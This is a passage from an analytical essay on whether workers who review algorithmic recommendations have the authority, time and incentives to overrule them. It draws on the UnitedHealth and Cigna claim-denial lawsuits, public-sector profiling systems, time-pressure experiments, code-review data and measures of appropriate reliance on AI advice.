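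UnitedHealth denies that the tool, nH Predict, decides coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians called medical directors. The director reviews the patient's records under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company says the tool helps patients and staff plan for discharge and helps coordinators choose when to review a stay, though coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

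On this account, coordinators have plenty of formal authority to depart from the system. A coordinator who thinks the projection is too short can approve more days on her own, and she needs a physician's agreement only to stop paying.

But both accounts could be partly true. Even if a physician makes every denial and never sees the projection, the coordinator still decides whether to approve another week or refer the case. If long stays count against her, she has a reason to refer a patient she would otherwise have approved, and some of those referrals will end in denials. We can't tell from the physician's signature whether the coordinator felt free to keep approving. We would need to know how managers used the projections when they assessed her.

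UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also denies the paragraphs about targets and discipline, each in a single sentence. Such brief denials are common and don't show whether the company disputes that a target existed, the 1% figure, or only the claim that it punished people for missing the target. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports the target and the risk of discipline as fact, but no court has yet made a finding on either.

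Some relevant evidence may come out in the case. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. The company had argued that it should produce only documents about medical directors. Including coordinators makes sense if the question is whether workers could overrule the projections in practice, since it was the coordinators who allegedly had to stay close to them.

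The case is narrower than the publicity suggests, because federal law displaced most of the plaintiffs' claims and only two contract claims survive. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court has not yet decided whether the tool makes those decisions.

As of early October 2026, there has been no trial, and the court has not certified a class, which would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) required the plaintiffs to ask for certification by 31 December 2026 and the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts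 and required both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows a further scheduling order on 18 September.

### Where the 90% error rate comes from

Many reports repeat the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which would give a coordinator excellent grounds for ignoring the tool if it were true. The complaint bases this figure on the outcomes of appeals, not on a measurement of the tool. It alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials, and it does so "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe this but don't claim to know it first-hand.

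People who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, better records or relatives with time to pursue the insurer. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would not know whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. The 0.2% figure also comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

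Federal inspectors have published better figures on a related question. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It covered 19 insurers, which account for about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

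For every 1,000 denials, that makes 180 appeals, of which 171 succeeded and nine failed. Nobody appealed the other 820. If we treat every result on appeal as correct, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17.1%, if all 820 were right, to 99.1%, if all were wrong. The inspectors were suitably careful in concluding that some patients had initially been refused care they needed and that the unappealed denials were a cause for concern.

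A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. The hospital may have sent better records with the appeal, or the insurer may have decided the case wasn't worth contesting. Still, it would be odd for a sound process to have 95% of its appealed decisions reversed, even if people mostly appealed the strongest cases.

The error rate of denials would also differ from the tool's error rate, even if every denial had followed the tool's advice. Suppose a system recommends a decision on each of 1,000 requests, the insurer always follows it, and 120 requests are denied. If 90% of those denials are wrong and all the approvals are right, the system has made 108 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, an error rate of 10.8%. A worker who believed the system was wrong 90% of the time would badly misjudge most of its advice. nH Predict estimates length of stay, so a proper test would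 compare the days it projected with the days patients needed.

The inspectors found that naviHealth handled half of all the admission requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. This doesn't necessarily confirm the lawsuit's 90% figure, because UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission reviews in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' data, and that medical directors never relied on it to deny admission. If this is right, the 97% reflects how people at naviHealth reviewed requests without the tool. The inspectors asked whether contractors were getting proper training and oversight.

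The same caution applies to a Senate investigation that the Minnesota court cites. The investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. A new contractor and a new tool arrived together, so we can't tell from the rise which of them was responsible, or whether staff targets played a part.

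These data do help with one part of the threshold. If wrong denials come to light only on appeal, and people appeal 18% of denials, most wrong denials never come back to the person who made them. But an approval that runs past the projected date would show up in any report that compares stays with projections. Under those conditions, F would be small and B large even if no manager threatened anyone.

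### Poland and Allegheny County

In 2014, Poland's public employment offices began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report from the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, describes how the system worked. A clerk asked the person a series of questions and entered the answers, and the software assigned the profile. Clerks were allowed to change the profile, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Accounts of the system attribute this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

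Only the second of these concerns practical authority. A clerk who thinks the computer is objective has a low p, and one who is afraid of her supervisor has a high threshold, but both leave the profile alone, so the rate of changes can't distinguish between them. It also can't show how often the profiles were wrong. If the software had been right 99% of the time, a change in one case out of 100 would have been about right. Some clerks may also have overruled the software without changing a profile, by recording answers they knew would produce the one they wanted. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the system the following year.

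Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more freedom to disagree with the system. Call screeners there use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether the county should investigate a report of possible child abuse or neglect. The score estimates the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For some of the highest scores, the county requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides the system, but in other cases the score is only advice.

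Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed these workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They found that workers' reliance on the score depended partly on organisational pressures and incentives, on what workers knew about a family that the model didn't, and on how they rated the model's abilities against their own. These interviews are better evidence about practical authority than the Polish rate, because the researchers could ask workers why they went along with the score. But they cover only one agency, and workers may not know, or may not want to tell a researcher, how much they worry about their managers.

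Workers also disagreed with the score because the model predicts removal from home over the next two years, whereas a screener has to decide whether a child is in danger now. She may accept that the prediction is accurate and still think that the family doesn't need an investigation today. The threshold doesn't capture this kind of disagreement well. In such cases, p has to mean the chance that following the recommendation is the wrong decision, which can be high even when the prediction is correct. An organisation that counts every departure from the score as distrust of the model would misunderstand why she overruled it.

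### Legal liability

Professionals also have to consider their legal liability. If a doctor departs from an AI's advice and the patient is harmed, a court may treat the advice as evidence against her.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors and judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

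This is roughly what it means for B to be larger than F, at least when the AI recommends standard care. But part of the difference comes from the standard of care, because a doctor who rejects advice to give standard care is also giving unusual treatment. The result would be more worrying if people had punished doctors for giving standard care against the AI's advice.

A later experiment is closer to the analyst's situation, because it concerns a person who misses something the AI found. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient toward the radiologist when told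 how often the AI raises false alarms. This seems reasonable, since a radiologist who dismisses a warning from a system that often raises false alarms has not been obviously careless.

Neither experiment involved real trials, where jurors hear expert witnesses, deliberate together and get instructions on the law. Many disputes also settle before a jury sees them. But a worker's threshold for overriding the system depends on the blame she expects, so even a mistaken fear of liability can stop her. Employers make this fear worse if they keep a permanent record of every time she disagreed with the system without noting when she was right.

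### The employer's case for limits

Employers have good reasons to limit overrides, including consistency. If two patients have the same injuries and the same help at home, it seems unfair for one to get ten more days of care because she had a more generous coordinator. A shared projection gives staff the same starting point, and requiring them to explain departures from it makes it easier to see whether similar cases were treated similarly.

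Overrides also cost money, because somebody has to review them and, in insurance, a needless extension spends funds that could pay for other patients' care. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control spending, and that the government expects insurers to limit unnecessary care. The argument is sound in general, but it needs more scrutiny when it comes from a company that keeps some of the savings. A target close to the projected length of stay may reduce necessary care as well as waste, and both reductions lower the insurer's costs.

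The strongest reason against letting workers overrule the system is probably that they can use their discretion badly. A coordinator might approve more days for patients whose relatives complain loudly, or make less favourable assumptions about patients of another race. Workers can also make honest mistakes. The fashion company's employees thought they understood a simple algorithm and lost sales by overruling it.

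According to the formula for residual error, the employer is right to limit overrides in some cases. In the earlier example, the strong model got 2% of figures wrong, and the poor checker raised this to 5.9% by acting on all his doubts. If penalties made him act on only a quarter of them, the residual error would fall to about 3%. With the weak model and good checker, the same reduction more than doubled the errors. A manager therefore needs to know whether her staff's overrides improve the results before she can choose a sensible limit, and penalizing every override makes this harder to learn because it leaves her few overrides to examine.

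She can often do better with a limit that makes wrong changes harder than right ones. The analyst's firm could let staff change a growth rate only if they attach the page of the accounts that supports the new figure. This would take the colleague five minutes when the model has made a mistake, but he would rarely find such a page when the model is right. The same rule would also block every correction to the sales forecast, because no page of the accounts shows next year's sales.

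## Checking whether workers have time to disagree

A rule that staff must attach a page of the accounts to every correction is useless if they have no time to look for the page. In his note, the colleague says he recalculated ten growth rates and looked up 15 copied figures. Suppose each growth rate takes him six minutes and each copied figure two, for a total of an hour and a half. If the model finished the draft at 11:15 and he sent the report at noon, he can't have done everything he describes. If he had three hours, the analyst still can't conclude that he did the checks, because he may have spent the time on something else.

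### How much checking fits in a day

The same arithmetic applies to a whole job. Suppose a reviewer gets 400 items in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each. If a real check takes six minutes, he can check 80 items, or 20%, and has to pass the other 320 along unchecked. If he instead spends 72 seconds on every item, he won't properly check any of them.

In the formula for residual error, this lowers c from 1 to 0.2. For the weak model with good checking, the result is

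0.10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.90 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 8.76%.

The reviewer is as skilled as before and free to act on every doubt, but the error rate after review has risen from 3.8% to about 8.8%. With no checking, it would be 10%.

This assumes he picks the 80 items at random. If he can tell which items are risky, he does much better. The table shows invented cases in which 40 of the 400 items are wrong.

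| How he picks 80 items | Wrong items among them | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8 | 8.8% |
| By a fairly good sign of risk | 24 | 5.5% |
| By a perfect sign of risk | 40 | 2.2% |
| By a misleading sign | 2 | 10.0% |

A worker can choose which items to check by looking for a sign of likely error, such as whether the model calculated a figure or copied it. With a perfect sign, he does better than if he had checked everything, because he has fewer correct items to spoil, but a full day of checking with a misleading sign makes no overall difference. Someone therefore has to test the sign against past errors, as with confidence scores.

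The sign also has to be quick to read. If he spends 20 seconds judging each item's risk, that takes more than two hours and leaves time for only 57 checks. If 30% of those 57 items are wrong, as in the second row, the residual error is 6.8% instead of 5.5%. And his employer has to let him skip items openly, because if he must mark all 400 as "reviewed", the analyst can't tell which 80 he checked.

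### Why disagreeing takes longer

Six minutes may be enough to confirm that an item is right. If it looks wrong, the reviewer has to find the fault, make sure the mistake isn't his own, work out a better answer and often write a justification. If this takes another 14 minutes, one disagreement takes 20 minutes, the time his schedule allows for almost 17 items. That time is part of the fixed penalty for any override in the threshold for overruling a system, and he feels it most on his busiest days.

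The extra time also means he checks fewer items. With the weak model, he doubts about one item in ten, so a check takes 7.4 minutes on average. He gets through 65 items instead of 80, and the residual error is 9.0%. If he uses the fairly good sign of risk, he doubts about a quarter of the items he opens. His average rises to 9.6 minutes, he gets through 50 items, and the residual error is 7.2% instead of 5.5%. A manager who sets the schedule by timing routine approvals will therefore underestimate the time needed most for the reviewer who is best at finding problems.

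Some disagreements take almost no extra time. When the colleague looks up a copied figure and finds a different one in the accounts, he already has the replacement. But if he doubts the sales forecast, he may need a day to build another. If he is short of time, he will probably correct the copied figures and leave the forecast alone, even if he doubts it more.

Some evidence suggests that people spend longer when the AI is wrong, but that the extra time is not always enough. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of clinical annotation by Levy and others in which people spent more time on items where the AI's recommendation was wrong, but were still less accurate on those items than on the ones it got right.

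### Interruptions, queues and fatigue

A reviewer who has six minutes per item may still not get six uninterrupted minutes. If a colleague interrupts him four minutes into a check, he may have to start again, whereas an approval that takes five seconds is hardly ever interrupted. If he loses five minutes to each of 12 interruptions a day, he has time for ten fewer checks.

Queues form because work arrives unevenly. Suppose checks take six minutes on average but vary widely, and items arrive at random. In the simplest model from queueing theory, if the reviewer is busy for a share u of the day, an item waits on average

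6 × u / (1 − u) minutes

before he starts on it. That is 24 minutes if he is busy 80% of the time and almost two hours if he is busy 95% of the time. A schedule that fills his day exactly looks efficient, but people will soon be asking him where their work is, and he can clear the queue fastest by approving things.

Fatigue makes a check less likely to find an error, even if he spends the same amount of time on it. If he finds 80% of errors in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, checking every item leaves 5.3% of the weak model's output wrong instead of 3.8%. A longer working day would give him more time to check but could make him miss a larger share of errors.

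### Experiments on time pressure

Swaroop and his co-authors tested whether people follow an AI more when they are in a hurry. Participants acted as doctors and chose medicines for sick aliens, using rules that differed for each alien. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Participants could go over the 60 seconds without losing the puzzle.

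In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the AI's advice appeared before they answered, they followed inferior or wrong advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If this happens at work too, employees may not start checking carefully again as soon as a firm relaxes its deadlines.

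In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without them. The table shows the change from no timers to timers. Participants got half a mark for an acceptable but inferior medicine.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Followed inferior or wrong advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
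| After a first answer | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
| A random mix, sometimes with no advice | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 |
| Never | n/a | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |

Under time pressure, only the group that saw the AI's advice first clearly followed more bad advice. People in this group became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what the analyst needs her colleague to do. A manager who saw only speed and scores would have thought the timers a success, because this group worked almost twice as fast and its average score hardly fell. She might have been right, since people without AI lost 15 points under the same pressure.

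In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Participants answered first, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for that final decision. Giving them less time to study the problem beforehand did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, and the effect depended on the task.

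People in a hurry may keep whatever answer they already have, which would explain both results. They would keep the AI's answer if it came first and their own if they answered first. Cao and her co-authors did find that participants tended to stick with their first responses. The explanation fits the second row of the table less well, since reliance rose slightly there, but those timers hurried people at both stages. If this explanation is right, deadlines are especially harmful in jobs like the colleague's, where the model writes the first draft.

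A smaller study suggests the same about medical advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), their reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 estimates in each condition. The researchers present this small increase only as suggestive. Participants were practically as confident under time pressure as without it, so they apparently didn't feel that hurrying had made their estimates worse.

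At work, time pressure usually comes from a line of people waiting rather than an on-screen clock. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, simulated such a line with a customer service task. According to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, about 400 people took part. Some got advice from a good algorithm, some from a poor one and some got none, and customers arrived at different speeds. People used the advice more when the algorithm was better and also when the workload was higher.

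The first effect is desirable, but a worker can't judge whether the advice is correct from the length of the customer line. Accepting a few more errors may still be sensible when each minute is worth more. The danger is greater with a poor algorithm, and participants who had one made slightly worse recommendations than those with none.

Snyder and her co-authors also found that advice often didn't save time. Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the algorithm was good and the workload was high, even though they would have gained from working faster in every condition. In the other conditions, they presumably spent the time deciding whether to take the advice. An employer who raises quotas because staff now have AI may therefore be counting on time the staff haven't saved. When the algorithm was good and the workload was high, participants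 became especially fast in later rounds as they increasingly defaulted to the advice. That is efficient as long as the algorithm stays good, but they would have trouble noticing if it got worse.

### Cigna's PxDx

The US health insurer Cigna appears to have left its doctors almost no time to disagree with a computer. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, which is much simpler than a language model. Its software flags claims that don't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for particular illnesses. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign 50.

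With an average of 1.2 seconds per denial, the doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully, but not many. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, which is enough time for at most 1,500 four-minute reviews, or 0.5% of the claims. The monthly totals show the same problem without relying on that average. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about 3,000 per working day. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours a day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

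The business case also depended on quick reviews. Former executives said processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, which was often more than the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so the saving would have disappeared if a doctor had reviewed each claim in the ordinary way. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors who signed the denials would learn of few of their mistakes.

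Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said only a small subset of services went through PxDx. According to a television interview carried by OPB, it also said automation gave doctors time for more complex reviews.

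The last point is reasonable, since a reviewer should save time on simple items to spend it on hard ones, but it isn't clear how much time the doctors gained. In a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctor recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do good work in the four minutes that Cigna's dashboards listed for a request to approve treatment in advance. The best defence of PxDx is probably that if the list is accurate, a doctor who opens the file will seldom find a reason to disagree. We can't tell whether the list is accurate without a sample of properly reviewed denials.

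Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) they accuse it of denying thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to continue, citing Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial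 lawsuit*.

Two named plaintiffs remain after *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed a third in August. Later that month, in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their class certification brief. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut and shares witnesses with this one. The California court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

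### When code changes doubled

Software companies keep unusually good records of who reviews what. Before a developer's change joins the main code, a colleague can comment on it, approve it or ask for corrections. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. ("Merged" means accepted into the main code.)

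At one company, the average active developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The total number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

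The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved silently about doubled. The workload calculation predicts this pattern for someone who has a fixed amount of time for real checks and can absorb extra work only by approving it unchecked. But a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, because the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong.

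Careful review also stayed slow. Before the rise in volume, 90% of changes with a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell, but He and his co-authors conclude that this was because more changes bypassed careful human review.

Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written changes less attention because AI wrote them. When He and his co-authors compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, and the review took about 20% longer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans at 224 organisations reviewed AI-written changes less often, with a typical gap of eight percentage points, but that the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the data by contributor. Both results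 suggest that volume and who submits the work matter more than the AI label.

The share of changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so most of the extra work ended up in the product. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise, so the company didn't fill its code with changes that developers had to remove at once. Still, the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%, which is a larger change than "flat" suggests.

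The merge rate is a very weak measure of review quality, because reviewers who approve everything also produce a high rate. Reverts are better evidence, but a revert happens only if someone notices a defect, traces it to a change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose 5% of changes used to be defective and developers reverted one in five of those. If 8% are now defective but busier developers revert only one in eight, the revert rate is 1% in both periods.

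Bug fixes per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for changes in general. He and his co-authors can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that developers who submitted AI-written changes were not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix within the next two weeks, which is mildly reassuring. But they had no data on outages, on defects that surface months later, or on whether the code has become harder to maintain.

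The revert rate may also have held steady because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer had time to look for, or because human comments had rarely caught serious bugs. In either case, the company lost less than the fall in commented reviews suggests.

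## Measuring whether people overrule the right cases

The revert rate couldn't show whether the software company's reviewers had stopped the right changes, and an override rate has the same weakness. Suppose two clerks, Ruth and Tom, each decide whether to pay 100 invoices, with advice from a model that is right about 90 of them. Ruth overrides the ten wrong answers, and Tom overrides ten of the correct ones. Both agree with the model 90% of the time, which matches its accuracy and so looks well calibrated. But Ruth makes 100 correct decisions and Tom makes 80. (With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one is always right, and overriding a correct one is always wrong.)

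Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if a model is 90% accurate and people agree with it 90% of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Someone who overrode ten out of 100 answers at random would, on average, change nine correct answers and one wrong one, and finish with 82 correct decisions, so Tom does slightly worse than chance. Anyone who overrides this model more than 20% of the time must do worse than the model alone, because at most ten of the overrides can be right.

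From the equations of Schoeffer and colleagues, a manager can work out how many overrides were right if she knows the final accuracy, the rate of agreement and the model's accuracy, all as percentages:

right overrides = (100 + final accuracy − agreement − model accuracy) / 2.

This gives (100 + 100 − 90 − 90) / 2 = 10 for Ruth and (100 + 80 − 90 − 90) / 2 = 0 for Tom. The calculation works only for yes-or-no decisions, and only if someone later establishes the correct answers.

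### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

The manager still wouldn't know what the clerks would have decided alone. When Tom accepts a correct answer, he may have known it already or copied it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer, look at the AI's advice, and answer again. They leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice, because it's impossible to tell which one the person relied on. They calculate two rates from the remaining cases.

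- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

The table shows invented results for another clerk, Maria, who used the same model for 100 invoices.

| Maria's first answer | Model's advice | Invoices | What she did | Correct final decisions |
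|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Kept her answer | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switched on 15 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Kept her answer on 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Kept her answer | 0 |

Her RAIR is 15/25, or 60%, and her RSR is 6/8, or 75%. She would have been right on 73 invoices alone and is right on 86 with the model's help. The model alone would have been right on 90. She got four fewer right than the model because she rejected ten of its correct answers but only six of its wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so Maria fails their test even though both her rates are well above half.

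Her RSR depends on only eight invoices, so one more mistake would have lowered it by 12.5 percentage points. This problem gets worse as models improve, because they give wrong advice less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, people gave up a wrong answer for correct advice 29.6% of the time on average (the RAIR) and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (the RSR). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, about as often as they switched to correct advice, so they mostly just preferred their own answers. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction,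 people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This is better evidence that they could tell the difference, although the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant.

An intervention can improve one rate and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than people given feature-based ones, but a lower RSR than people given no explanation. A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, so the gain came from accepting correct advice more often, which doesn't help an employer who wants staff to catch errors.

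Schoeffer and colleagues object that many jobs include no independent first answer, and that people who have to give one may cling to it. The analyst's colleague, for example, sees the model's draft before he has calculated anything. He could calculate 20 growth rates before opening the draft, which would fairly test those 20 but use up some of the time the model was supposed to save. There is also no agreed standard for measuring this, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the existing measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across different kinds of work.

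### Following too seldom or on the wrong cases

Maria lost points partly because she followed the model too seldom and partly because she followed it on the wrong invoices. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two losses. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she ends up following the AI. Maria and the model disagreed on 33 invoices, and she followed it on 17 of them, or 52%. An ideal clerk who could always tell which of them was right would have followed it on 25, or 76%, and made 98 correct decisions. (She would still get two wrong, because Maria and the model both had the wrong answer.)

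An ideal clerk who had to follow the model on exactly 17 of the disagreements, but could choose which, would pick 17 of the 25 invoices on which the model was right. She would make 65 + 17 + 8 = 90 correct decisions. Maria therefore lost 98 − 90 = 8 correct decisions by following the model too rarely, and another 90 − 86 = 4 by following it on the wrong invoices.

Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that anyone could gain from combining the person and the AI. Here that is 98 − 90 = 8, because the model alone gets 90. Maria's reliance loss is 1.0 and her discrimination loss is 0.5. A total above 1 means she would have done better by accepting all the model's answers.

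The two losses need different remedies. Maria might follow the model more often if her manager told her it is right 90% of the time, but she would still need help recognising the invoices it gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others on questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the drop in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In a reanalysis of another experiment, people who decided before seeing the AI's prediction relied on it at closer to the ideal rate, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

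The benchmark can be unfair because Maria's ideal clerk knows which answers are right, even though the invoices might not contain enough information for anyone to tell. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases and working out how well someone could do knowing only each case's group. Their method assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, but someone revising a sales forecast may settle on a number in between.

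The more a measure can distinguish, the more records it needs.

| Measure | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Override rate | The model's output and the final decision |
| Right and wrong overrides | Also the correct answer |
| RAIR and RSR | Also the person's answer before seeing the advice |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Also the information available in each case and the value of each outcome |

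### What a low override rate can mean

Many organisations have only the records in the top row. Suppose the analyst's firm finds that her colleague changes 2% of the model's figures. The model may be accurate enough that few figures need changing, or he may trust it too much, fear the penalties for overruling it, or have no time to check.

The firm can use a blind second review to test whether the model is good. A second reviewer recalculates a random sample of the accepted figures from the accounts, without seeing the model's answers or the colleague's decisions, which might sway her. If she finds two errors in 200 figures, the colleague probably had little to correct. If she finds 20, he is missing errors or choosing not to correct them.

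The firm can find out which by planting errors in the model's drafts and counting how many he corrects. Suppose he corrects ten out of 50. The firm then gives him drafts with 50 similar errors in a confidential session, with plenty of time and no consequences. If he finds only 12, he can't recognise these errors or doesn't think the model's figures need checking. If he finds 40, he can catch them, but something about his ordinary work stops him.

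Time logs can help show why the colleague leaves wrong figures unchanged. If he corrects most of the planted errors on quiet days but few on busy ones, he probably lacks time. If he opens the accounts, spends several minutes on a wrong figure and still leaves it alone, he is more likely afraid to change it. The firm can also ask him in confidence whether he left any figures unchanged last month that he thought were wrong, and why.

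| Explanation | Blind review of accepted figures | Planted errors at work | Planted errors in the confidential session | Time logs | Confidential answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | Few errors | Corrects most | Finds most | Enough time for checks | "I seldom disagree with it." |
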